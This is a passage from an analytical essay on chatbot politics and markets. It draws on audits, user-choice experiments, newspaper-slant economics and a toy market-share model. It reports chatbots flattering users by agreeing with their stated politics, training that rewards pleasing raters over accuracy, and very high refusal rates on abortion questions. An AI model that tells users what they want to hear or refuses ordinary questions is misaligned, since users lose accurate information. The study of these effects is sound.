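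The models that mostly refuse also give few answers to measure. Grok's score of 0.07 with strong conservatives comes from about 20 answers out of 150. Timoneda measured how far the score rises with each step from conservative to liberal, then recalculated it as if every refused answer had been the one that most weakened the pattern. GPT-5.5's score still rises by between 0.32 and 1.08 points per step in the worst cases, so it shows accommodation even then. For Grok, the range runs from −2.27 to 2.56, so even the direction is unknown.

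That test is extreme because it assumes that the answers Grok withheld were nothing like the ones it gave. A milder test assumes that if Grok would answer a user as a conservative, it would also answer the same user as a liberal. Under that assumption, its answers to the two extremes differ by at least 3.3 points. Claude's gap could be zero even under the milder assumption, so the only solid finding about Claude concerns which users it answers.

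The main results hold with either GPT-5.5 or Claude as the only scorer, which reduces the worry about using these models to score answers. Timoneda's comparison of the models' scores with 700 hand-scored answers was a weaker check, because those answers came from an older GPT model that never argued for restricting abortion. It doesn't show how well the scorers handle conservative answers, which include most of Grok's.

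### How the results fit together

The newspaper's test and Timoneda's both used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, so different versions can't explain why their results look so different. The newspaper recorded which arguments an answer contained, while Timoneda recorded whether the model endorsed a view. An answer that lays out both sides counts as balance in the first test and as a refusal in the second. Claude gave both sides 57 percent of the time in the newspaper's test and refused 92 percent of the abortion questions in Timoneda's, and both figures could easily reflect the same caution. GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided in the newspaper's test and the most willing to take a position in Timoneda's.

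The newspaper also averaged over many subjects. Grok leaned left more often than right overall, but its answer on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning and its answers on abortion favored restrictions. It may be conservative on a few prominent issues and fairly ordinary on the rest, which would fit xAI's practice of correcting particular answers that Musk disliked.

Grok is to the right of its largest rivals, though less consistently than its marketing suggests. A person who picks Grok for its politics will notice the difference only on some subjects, and will often get no opinion. Grok 4.3 refused to answer the first question about abortion 98 percent of the time when users had revealed nothing about themselves.

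### Why chatbots accommodate their users

Accommodation probably begins in post-training. As Timoneda describes the usual method, a developer has the chatbot write four to nine answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

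Suppose a prompt reads, "I think rent control is a disaster. Am I right?" One answer agrees, and another says that economists find both costs and benefits. If raters prefer the agreeable answer even slightly more often, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. The chatbot then learns to agree with users on other topics too, because this kind of training generalizes to new prompts. This can happen even if the raters share no political bias, because people like to hear that they are right.

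Training a chatbot further on people's ratings can make its answers worse. The developer wants good answers but can only reward highly rated ones, and beyond a certain point the training rewards pleasing raters more than being right. Ratings don't fully explain accommodation, though. Developers also write rules for the raters and add filters afterwards, which could be why the same training produces a chatbot that agrees with users about pizza but stays silent about abortion. Outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a given answer.

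This origin complicates the market argument because ratings of individual answers, like sales, reward what people like. A developer with no political aim that trained its chatbot on these ratings would still end up with one that told people what they wanted to hear.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic mean by neutral

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want politically neutral models, and both have published tests for neutrality. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts, worded with five different political slants, and grades the answers for bias. Its published rules for models include the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". A neutral model in this sense has no political aims of its own but still engages with the subject, even if the question is loaded.

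Anthropic measures even-handedness by giving a model pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions, such as a case for stricter gun laws and a case against them, and comparing how it handles the two. Neutrality here means treating both sides alike. A model that refused both requests would meet that standard but be useless, which may be why Anthropic also reports refusal rates.

A model that writes a fiery essay for whichever side the user requests is even-handed, but each reader gets a one-sided essay. A model with no agenda might still write better essays for one side because its training data contained more good essays for that side.

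Neither company's published documents explain how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Both tests use a single message, so they can't detect accommodation that builds up over a conversation. On abortion, GPT-5.5 agreed with strong liberals but only partly agreed with strong conservatives, and Claude answered one group far more often than the rest. Both differences would be easy to miss in a test that never gives the user an identity.

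Outsiders also have trouble checking the companies' results. Brookings criticizes OpenAI for explaining little about how it wrote its prompts and giving no way to reproduce the test. It adds that neither company has said clearly whether a developer could game its test or whether anyone outside has audited it. Timoneda proposes instead that developers publish, with each release, how many users the model answers on a contested subject, how much that number and the content of the answers depend on users' politics, and what a refusal conveys. Buyers would learn more from this than from a single neutrality score, but they would still be relying on the developer's figures unless someone else also ran the test.

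### Variety without a choice between products

The market argument depends on people with different values getting different answers by using different chatbots, but a single chatbot can also give them different answers by accommodating what each person has told it. On abortion, GPT-5.5's scores for strong liberals and strong conservatives were 3.6 points apart. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Grok would have changed the score by about 4.8 points for a strong conservative and about 4.4 for a strong liberal. If Grok's few answers are typical, what a person had told the chatbot affected the score almost as much as which company had made it.

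The effect can carry over into new conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) created two ChatGPT users with opposite opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programs. They entered these opinions either as custom instructions, which a user types into the settings, or through the memory feature, which stores details from earlier chats. They then asked about other subjects in new chats. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more in its answers to the Republican-leaning user, and "democracy" and "global" more in its answers to the Democratic-leaning user. The test used only eight questions and an older model, and some of the variation was chance.

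Typing one's opinions into the settings is a kind of choice, close to the personalization Altman promised. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that memory affected the answers in much the same way, although ChatGPT, not the user, selects what to store. It saved nothing when they repeated one set of statements up to ten times, but it did save the opinions after they discussed them at length. A user who has such discussions for other reasons may end up with a more conservative or more progressive chatbot without having asked for one.

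This could be seen as the market working unusually well, since everyone gets congenial answers without having to research rival products or give up the better coding tool. But users can't compare their answers with what other people get, so they can't easily tell whether the chatbot is informing them or just agreeing with them. Rival chatbots also become harder to compare. A conservative who reads that ChatGPT leans left, then tries it after mentioning her views and finds it quite reasonable, may conclude that the reviewers were wrong, when ChatGPT simply gave them different answers.

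Accommodation also makes sales a weaker guide to which values customers want. If a liberal and a conservative both renew their ChatGPT subscriptions because they like its politics, they are endorsing different values. OpenAI would learn that both were satisfied, but not which stance either preferred. A small company selling a conservative chatbot would lose the conservative as a customer, because he would think ChatGPT was already conservative.

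Developers control how far a chatbot accommodates its users' views and which users it accommodates. GPT-5.5 went only halfway toward agreeing with strong conservatives, and Gemma didn't take a position on abortion with any user. A strong liberal whom Grok agreed with in February would probably have received a mildly restrictive answer or a refusal by July, despite having the same subscription and opinions.

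## Whether people choose a chatbot for its politics

Chatbots give different answers on some political subjects, but sales figures don't show whether people choose a chatbot because of those answers. An experiment can test this by offering people two chatbots that differ only in their politics, and a 2026 study came close to this.

### A choice between a left bot and a right bot

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes two chatbots the researchers built to check political headlines. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and began each answer with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning sites and principles. Both had to cite a fact-checking organization such as Snopes when they could.

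The researchers had 293 American adults choose one of the bots and use it to check eight headlines. The menu didn't call either bot liberal or conservative. It gave examples of the outlets each would draw on, including *The Guardian*, MSNBC and *Mother Jones* for the left bot and Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax for the right bot. Most liberals and conservatives picked the one on their own side:

| Participants | Chose the left bot | Chose the right bot |
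|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

Since the bots shared a model and were both free, participants gave up nothing by choosing one for its politics. A conservative who switches from ChatGPT to Arya loses whatever ChatGPT does better. The experiment therefore shows what people prefer when the bots are otherwise equal, but not how much performance or money they would give up for that preference.

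The names of the outlets suggest how reliable a bot will be as well as its politics. A conservative who chose the left bot may have thought that *The Guardian* checks facts more carefully than Breitbart. The right bot was in fact slightly less accurate. Across this study and a companion study, it recognized true headlines 80 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 88 to 91 percent for the left bot. Participants also couldn't choose a neutral bot, so the moderates' choices don't show that three-quarters of them wanted a left-leaning one.

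People who chose their bot changed their beliefs only slightly more than people who had no choice. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale, before and after asking the bot. When the bot they had chosen correctly confirmed a true headline, their trust rose by 1.09 points on average, and when it correctly rejected a false one, their trust fell by 0.85. In the companion study, 412 people had to use both bots in turn, so most of them spent half the time with one they might not have picked. Their trust rose by 0.93 points and fell by 0.78 in the same two cases. A bot's perceived politics had a small effect, and only for true headlines that favored the other side.

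People also believed the bots' mistakes. When a chosen bot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 1.02 points, about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Someone who picks a fact-checker for its politics is therefore likely to believe its errors too.

### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

X offers a similar choice outside the laboratory. Users can tag either Grok or Perplexity under a post to ask whether it is true, and can switch between them just by typing a different name. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, that question was the most common message people sent Grok in its first six months of answering posts on X.

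*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analyzed 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. X's political mix can't explain this difference, because a surplus of Republicans on the network would have shown up among both chatbots' users.

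The users may have been reacting to Grok's name and owner more than to its answers. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Perplexity's name had no such effect.

Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so Republicans who preferred Grok were not getting a fact-checker that spared their own side. The two were also similarly accurate on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. But the verdict sometimes depended on which chatbot the user tagged. When both rated the same post, one called it true and the other false in 13.6 percent of cases.

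### Interest in neutral answers

A conservative who picks a right-leaning bot over a left-leaning one might have preferred a neutral bot to both. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how people react to neutral answers in *Measuring Perceived Slant* (2025). They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, without naming the models. Across 180,126 ratings, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed.

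Grok is sold as anti-woke, but Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that readers from both parties rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. In a later round, which Hall describes for Free Systems, Grok ranked as the most left-leaning. These ratings predate some of xAI's edits, but large numbers of Republicans were already asking Grok for fact-checks.

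The researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, and readers saw less slant in them. Republicans also reported modestly more interest in using the models. This could mean that Republicans want neutrality, or that they want fewer left-leaning answers, since an answer in the middle is to the right of what most models usually give.

Hall favors the first explanation. He reports that Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers that readers had judged unslanted higher in quality than answers slanted in either direction, though each party was more forgiving of slant toward its own side. The finding may be partly circular, because calling an answer slanted is already a criticism of it, and people are slow to notice a slant they share.

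### What a balanced answer costs in approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that avoided this problem. Participants gave their own position on an issue rather than judging which party an answer favored. Each of the 7,434 Americans in the study rated answers on four of 20 contested issues, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. The questions came from Reddit posts. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote a separate answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for both. The raters didn't know which model had written an answer or what instructions it had received.

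The table shows how much people on each side agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", averaged over the 20 issues, on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
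| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer in two steps. They first discard any answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they pick the one with the smallest gap between how much it pleases each side. On the averages in the table, Grok's usual answer has a gap of only 0.01, but it is discarded at the first step because both sides prefer the balanced answer. The conservative argument survives the first step, since nothing else pleases conservatives as much, but its gap is 0.26. The balanced answer is therefore the neutral one on these averages. When Stray and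 colleagues applied the test to each issue separately, the balanced answer was the neutral one on 60 percent of them.

In the table, people's approval was only 0.06 higher for an answer on their own side than for the balanced answer, whichever side they were on. This suggests that a conservative chatbot has a rather small advantage over a balanced one on most subjects, even with conservatives.

On a few subjects the advantage is much larger. Conservatives' approval dropped by 26 percent when the answer on abortion was balanced instead of conservative, and liberals' approval fell by 14 percent on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". A buyer who feels this way about abortion has a good reason to want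 a Catholic or conservative chatbot rather than a balanced one.

People who approved of an answer were also more likely to say they would use the AI again. Stray and colleagues conclude from this that a neutral chatbot could be commercially viable. This is plausible, though survey participants can say they would use an AI again without having to do so.

Conservatives showed no special preference for Grok's answers when its name was hidden, and approved of them slightly less than of Claude's. Together with what Renault and colleagues found when they revealed the name, this suggests that Republicans are drawn at least partly to the brand. The evidence covers only one version of Grok and answers of about 150 words, and xAI has since released newer models.

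### What Americans use

The next table compares survey results from two sources. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of adults who ever use each chatbot. Epoch AI combined three surveys conducted with Ipsos in March and April, covering about 5,000 people, and published the number who had used each service in the past week and their household incomes.

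| Chatbot | Adults who ever use it | Weekly users in the combined sample | Weekly users with a household income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 1,611 | 60% |
| Gemini | 24% | 1,105 | 56% |
| Copilot | 17% | 590 | 64% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 359 | 37% |
| Grok | 8% | 221 | 56% |
| Claude | 6% | 201 | 80% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 39 | 33% |

Pew's figure for Claude predates the Pentagon dispute. Grok is the only chatbot in the table sold on its values. About half of American adults use a chatbot, so Grok has reached roughly one in six chatbot users. Most of them don't pay for it, judging by SpaceX's subscriber figures.

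In the experiment with the two bots, conservatives who picked the right-leaning bot made up nearly a quarter of all participants. Grok's share of chatbot users in Pew's survey is not far below that, but this overstates Grok's popularity because Pew counts anyone who ever uses it. In Epoch AI's sample, about seven times as many people used ChatGPT as Grok in a typical week.

Few people in Epoch AI's sample used the smaller value-branded chatbots, such as Arya and Magisterium AI. Users of these chatbots would have had to report them as some other service, and only 115 people, about 2 percent of the sample, reported using any other service. That group probably includes users of many products with no political or religious brand.

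Both surveys would be more useful here if they broke down each chatbot's users by party. The requests on X come closest to such a breakdown, but they cover only one network and one kind of task. In October 2026, Epoch AI began asking the same core questions every month, which should make it easier to see whether a political event moves people from one chatbot to another.

The available evidence shows clearer differences in income than in politics among the chatbots' users. Compared with American adults overall, half of whom live in households that earn $100,000 or more, Claude's users are much richer and Meta AI's are poorer. This is most likely because many people get Claude through work, while Meta puts its assistant in free apps such as Facebook and WhatsApp. Grok's users have incomes similar to those of Gemini's users, so Grok has not become a product for the rich or the poor. Few Americans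 with low incomes have used Claude, so its market share is very weak evidence of what they would think of its values.

### Why a preference seldom decides the choice

People mostly use chatbots for things other than politics. In *Americans and AI 2026*, the full report on Pew's survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information and 38 percent of employed adults use them at work, while 13 percent get news from them.

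Politics accounted for about half a percent of Claude conversations in the United States in April and May 2026, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses data released by Anthropic. It ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations ended in an explanation, and only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation.

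Claude's users may be less political than other chatbots' users, since so many of them use it for work. On X, 7.6 percent of all exchanges with Grok and Perplexity were requests for fact-checks, mainly about politics, economics and current events. Hall and his coauthors also estimated from a 2025 survey that one in five Americans already asked ChatGPT about politics. Political questions could still be a tiny share of conversations. Someone who asks one political question a month and 200 about other things counts toward that one in five, though only about half a percent of their questions are political.

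A rough calculation shows that a tiny difference in general quality can outweigh a chatbot's political appeal. Suppose a conservative has 200 conversations a month, one of them political, and values each conversation equally. A conservative chatbot would improve the political one by 0.06 on Stray and colleagues' scale. A rival that was better by about 0.0003 on each of the other 199 would cancel out that advantage. That difference is far too small for anyone to notice, and real chatbots differ by much more in how well they write code or summarize a document.

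Some conversations matter more to people than others. Someone who thinks abortion is murder may refuse to pay a company whose chatbot defends it, even if the chatbot writes good code. The Americans who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal also gave up a useful product on principle. The calculation applies to people with milder preferences, who are probably the majority, and it explains how they can sincerely prefer a chatbot that shares their politics but never look for one.

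People can also use more than one chatbot. Someone who writes reports with ChatGPT and asks Grok about the news would count as a user of both in Epoch AI's data. On X, where both Grok and Perplexity are available, people can choose between them by politics without giving up anything they use for work. That may be why the partisan split is so clear there, while a general-purpose assistant leads the overall market by a wide margin.

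Some people may not know they have a choice, or may assume their current chatbot already agrees with them. Surveys have not looked into this much. When Pew asked people who don't use chatbots why not, it offered five possible reasons: lack of interest, privacy, inaccuracy, not knowing how, and fear of judgment. Anyone put off by political bias could not say so, except perhaps by choosing inaccuracy.

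People talk to chatbots about politics more when an election is near. In eight states that held primaries in May 2026, the political share of Claude conversations rose from about 0.4 to 0.5 percent, while it hardly changed in 22 states that voted later. Free Systems estimates that the primaries raised the share by about 20 percent and expects it to reach around 0.7 percent nationally at the November elections. That would still be a small share, and somebody who wants help with a ballot will probably ask the chatbot already on their phone.

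Many people get political information from AI without choosing a chatbot. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue report on American elections, notes that only a small proportion of voters knowingly turn to chatbots for political information, but that journalists, election officials and campaigns increasingly use AI for research and writing. A voter who reads their work may be reading an account of an issue from a model that the journalist, official or campaign chose.

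## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares eight cases against four of the conditions a market must meet to settle the values of AI. (The fifth, that the costs fall on those who choose, bears mainly on whether buyers' choices can justify those values.)

| Case | Products differ | Buyers can see how | Buyers choose on that ground | New sellers can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
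| Grok | On some subjects | Partly, from published prompts | Some do on X; sales figures mix in other reasons | Yes, with an owner who can carry billions in losses |
| Arya | A lot on quizzes, less in open answers | Gab advertises the slant but not how it trains the model | Unknown | Yes, though X banned its account |
| Truth Search AI | In sources more than in answers | The links suggest more slant than the answers have | No evidence; it comes free with Truth Social | Yes, on Perplexity's model |
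| Gippr | Untested | From advertising only | Unknown | Yes, but its first version went offline after OpenAI's objection |
| Magisterium AI | In its sources; the models are Google's and OpenAI's | Yes, from links to church documents | Probably, but nobody has surveyed its users | Yes, on other companies' models |
| Gloo | Yes, on Gloo's own test | Partly, from a published method | Church leaders choose for their members | Yes, by tuning existing models |
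| Claude after the Pentagon dispute | In the companies' conduct | From the news, though the contracts are hard to compare | Some did, for a while at least | Untested; both companies were established |
| Federal purchasing | No consumer chatbot is known to have changed | Agencies can get documents the public may never see | The executive order requires it | Untested; the known suppliers are large |

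None of the cases clearly meets all four conditions. New sellers can usually enter the market, but the cheapest ways to do so don't reliably produce a different chatbot, as Truth Search AI's answers showed.

Having many developers also doesn't guarantee many different stances. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on the parties and issues of Sweden's 2026 election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral, whose makers are in three countries, took fairly similar positions. GPT differed mainly in being more neutral. Only Grok took distinct positions on several questions about migration, crime and gender.

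Buyers can check a chatbot's values most easily when the seller ties them to something it doesn't control, as Longbeard does with church documents. No comparable text exists for "anti-woke" or "truth-seeking".

People sort themselves by politics most visibly when they give up little by doing so, as with X users choosing between Grok and Perplexity and the participants He and colleagues studied. There is much less sign of sorting when it would mean giving up a better product. Either most people care little about a chatbot's values, or they care but not enough to accept worse answers to everything else. Economists who study newspapers have worked on a similar problem for two decades.

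### Why two newspapers can slant more than one

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) asked in *The Market for News* whether competition makes newspapers more accurate. They assumed that readers prefer news that fits their beliefs, and that a newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false. If unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, one paper can report that 200,000 more people are out of work and quote a gloomy economist, while another can report a rise of just 0.2 percentage points and quote a cheerful one.

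In their model, a reader's satisfaction with a newspaper is

*u − a·s² − c·(n − b)² − P*

Here *u* is the value of having any news, *s* is the slant, *n* is the news as the paper reports it, *b* is the reader's belief and *P* is the price. *a* measures how much readers dislike slant, and *c* measures how much they dislike being contradicted. If *c* is zero, readers want only information, and newspapers don't slant the news.

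If *c* is above zero and all readers share the belief *b*, a newspaper pleases them most by reporting a weighted average of that belief and the data, *d*:

*n = (c·b + a·d) / (a + c)*

For example, if *a* and *c* are equal, the value in the data is 0, and readers believe it is 1, the newspaper reports 0.5. A second newspaper would also report 0.5. Competition lowers the price but doesn't change the slant, so adding sellers doesn't correct a mistake that all the customers share.

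Competition can increase slant when readers disagree. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A single newspaper that wants to keep every reader aims at 0. Two rivals aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the beliefs of even the most extreme readers. If *a* and *c* are equal and the data are 0, the rivals report −0.75 and 0.75.

Rival newspapers move apart because it lets them charge higher prices. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006) explains this with two sellers on a beach. If they stand side by side in the middle, they can compete only on price, but if they move apart, each can charge more to customers who don't want a long walk. In the model, the gain from higher prices outweighs the loss of readers in the middle until the papers are 3 units apart, although readers' beliefs span only 2. One company that owned both papers would still offer two slants, but without a rival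 it would have no reason to make either paper more extreme than its most extreme readers. By the same logic, a company that offered several versions of one chatbot would make them less extreme than rival companies would.

The motive to differ from rivals in order to charge more is probably weaker for chatbots, because so many people use them for free. A seller that charges nothing has no price to raise, and by differing from its rivals it loses users whose values fall between its chatbot's and theirs.

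The history of newspapers also shows that partisan competition need not last. According to Free Systems, almost 90 percent of the American urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised their party ties, much as Gab advertises Arya's politics. In the twentieth century, as printing became cheaper and journalism became a profession, newspapers also began to compete by reporting neutral facts.

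Mullainathan and Shleifer also reach a more hopeful result, that a reader who buys both newspapers gets the full story if they slant in opposite directions. Each paper slants by leaving facts out, so the left-wing paper prints what the right-wing one omits. If both slant the same way, the second paper helps only if it slants less than the first. Variety among readers therefore matters more for accuracy than the number of newspapers, though it benefits only people who check more than one.

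### Readers, owners and newspaper slant

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested whether newspapers' political slant follows their readers or their owners. They picked out 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other in speeches in Congress in 2005. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro then counted these phrases in the news pages of 433 daily newspapers and classed a newspaper as right-leaning if its language resembled that of congressional Republicans.

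Within the same local market, right-leaning newspapers sold relatively better in more Republican ZIP codes, and left-leaning newspapers in more Democratic ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that an average newspaper would lose about 18 percent of its variable profit (profit before fixed costs) if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

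Papers mostly stayed close to that slant. Readers' politics explained 22 percent of the differences in measured slant between papers in the same state. Owners explained 4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After Gentzkow and Shapiro accounted for where papers were and who read them, two papers with the same owner were no more alike than two random papers. Readers' influence is probably larger than 22 percent suggests, because much of the variation in the slant measure was noise.

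A newspaper can also change its readers' politics, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance in each market to predict its politics, since a newspaper's slant is unlikely to determine how many people go to church. The link between readers' politics and slant was about as strong as before.

This is good evidence for the causal half of the market argument, at least for newspapers. Grok's record looks different, since many of the edits to it followed its owner's complaints. Both can be true because the 4 percent is an average over hundreds of papers, which a single determined owner would barely change. Gentzkow and Shapiro also warn that owners may have more influence on subjects in which they have a strong interest. They cite research that found papers covered a 1996 telecommunications law more favorably when their parent companies stood to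 gain from it. An instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk would fit that exception well.

An owner can also override a chatbot more easily than a newspaper. A newspaper's slant comes from the daily work of its reporters and editors, whom an owner would have to persuade or replace. An owner can have a chatbot's system prompt rewritten in an afternoon. Without figures on lost subscriptions, nobody can say whether Musk gave up profit for his opinions or guessed correctly what his customers wanted.

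### Where chatbots depart from newspapers

A newspaper prints the same front page for everyone in a city, so Gentzkow and Shapiro could measure slant from an archive, and any reader could compare the paper with a rival. But a chatbot's answers are private and may depend on who asks. An auditor has to ask his own questions, and the answers he gets may differ from those other users get.

Private, tailored answers also weaken the protection that Mullainathan and Shleifer found in reading both sides. Two chatbots that accommodate the same user both slant their answers in the same direction, so consulting the second adds little. In the conversations that Timoneda ran, when GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral took a position, they gave strong supporters of abortion rights much the same liberal answer. A user who consulted all three might have taken this for independent agreement. Strong opponents of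 abortion got much more varied answers, so the problem doesn't affect everyone equally. Chatbots can also invent facts, while the newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model only omit them, and a reader can't recover the truth by combining two invented accounts.

Fixed costs also matter more for chatbots. In the 2005 model, both newspapers are equally good apart from their slant, but a chatbot's quality depends heavily on how much the company spends on training before it serves anyone. A company with ten times as many customers can spend ten times as much on training at the same cost per customer. A small seller therefore tends to have a worse product, which keeps it small, unless it rents a model and accepts the supplier's values and rules.

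Newspapers also had fixed costs, and Gentzkow and Shapiro note that virtually every local market in the United States was a monopoly. Because these monopolies were local, a paper in a conservative city could lean right without competing against the big New York papers, and political slant varied from city to city. Chatbots are sold nationwide, so a conservative chatbot has to compete with ChatGPT everywhere.

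Chatbot users, unlike newspaper readers, can influence the product by rating its answers. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if each company trains its model on ratings from its own audience. They trained two copies of each open model, one on simulated ratings from a 90 percent Democratic group and the other on simulated ratings from a 90 percent Republican group. The two copies then answered 12 to 41 percent of 160 new political questions differently, depending on the model. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average.

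In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, small initial differences between the models could grow without anyone planning it. Conservatives gradually moved to the model slightly to the right of the others, their ratings moved it further right, and it then attracted more conservatives. This would give users real influence over a model's values, though they might not know they had it.

The effect depends on choices the companies make. Gentler training produced differences on only 3 to 4 percent of the questions for the two models tested that way. In a separate test on a smaller model, mixing the two groups' ratings cut the differences from 32 to 4 percent. The ratings were simulated and far more partisan than those of any large chatbot's audience are likely to be. The study doesn't show that any company's chatbot has drifted this way, and companies disclose little about how they use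 ratings.

### What a market share can hide

A small example shows how values and quality combine in a buyer's choice. Suppose users' views run evenly from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. A general-purpose assistant sits at 0.4 and a value-branded chatbot at 0.9, and they cost the same. Each user picks the one that scores higher on

*quality − t × distance*

Distance is the gap between the user's view and the chatbot's stance, and *t* measures how much users care about that gap. The assistant's quality is higher by *g*. The example keeps prices and positions fixed. If sellers could choose both, the example would have no stable outcome, because models like Mullainathan and Shleifer's have none when dissatisfaction rises linearly with distance.

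1. A user at *x*, between the two chatbots, is *x* − 0.4 from the assistant and 0.9 − *x* from the branded one. The branded chatbot is therefore closer by 2*x* − 1.3.
2. The user picks the branded chatbot if that advantage is worth more than the difference in quality, so that *t*(2*x* − 1.3) is greater than *g*. This is true for anyone to the right of 0.65 + *g*/(2*t*).
3. The branded chatbot's share is everyone from that point to 1, which is 0.35 − *g*/(2*t*).

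The formula works as long as *g*/*t* is below 0.5. The branded chatbot is closer than the assistant by exactly 0.5 for users at 0.9 and beyond, so if *g*/*t* is above 0.5, even those users prefer the assistant, and the branded chatbot's share is zero.

| Quality gap (*g*) | Weight on values (*t*) | *g*/*t* | Branded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.375 | 16.25% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 28.75% |
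| 1.5 | 4 | 0.375 | 16.25% |

The branded chatbot has no customers in the first row and 16.25 percent of them in the second, because users in the second row care twice as much about values. In the third row, users care as much about values as in the second, but the branded chatbot has nearly caught up in quality, and its share rises to 28.75 percent.

The second and fourth rows have the same share because the share depends only on the ratio of *g* to *t*. Users in the second row care twice as much about values, but they also face twice the quality gap. An analyst who knows that a conservative chatbot has 16.25 percent of the market therefore can't tell how much its buyers, or anyone else, care about its politics.

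The branded chatbot can have a share of zero even when users care about its stance. In the first row, a user at 0.9 would give up as much as 2 units of quality for that stance, but the quality gap is 3. A large share also doesn't mean that customers endorse an assistant's values. The branded chatbot's stance is closer to the views of the 35 percent of users to the right of 0.65, but in the second and fourth rows, fewer than half of them choose it. The rest are counted as satisfied customers of the other assistant, though they would switch to the branded chatbot if it were equally good.

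A price change could distinguish the two cases. Suppose the branded seller offers a discount that users value at 0.5 units of quality. Its share would rise to about 19.4 percent in the second row and to 22.5 percent in the fourth, because people who care less about values are easier to win over with a discount. But the discount would have to come when little else was changing, unlike X's price rise just after the announcement of Grok 3.

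Even when an experiment holds prices equal, *t*, the weight people put on politics, can remain uncertain. Törnberg and colleagues use results from an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared and chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when correct answers earned them money. The partisan gap in the first task was 10.3 percentage points, but nobody measured how different the systems' politics looked to participants. On a political scale from −1 to 1, the gap would put *t* at 1.03 if participants saw a certain difference between the systems, and at 2.07 if they saw a difference half as large.

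Gentzkow and Shapiro could estimate readers' tastes because they had measured each newspaper's slant separately and knew its circulation by ZIP code. Audits give rough measures of chatbots' slant, but companies don't publish data on their users' politics.

Habit is a further complication. In the same experiment, 71 percent of participants returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had chosen at random among four. They may have liked its quality or its politics, or they may not have bothered to reconsider. A chatbot that came first, or came with a phone, can keep customers for years because they don't reconsider.

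### When the assistant accommodates everyone

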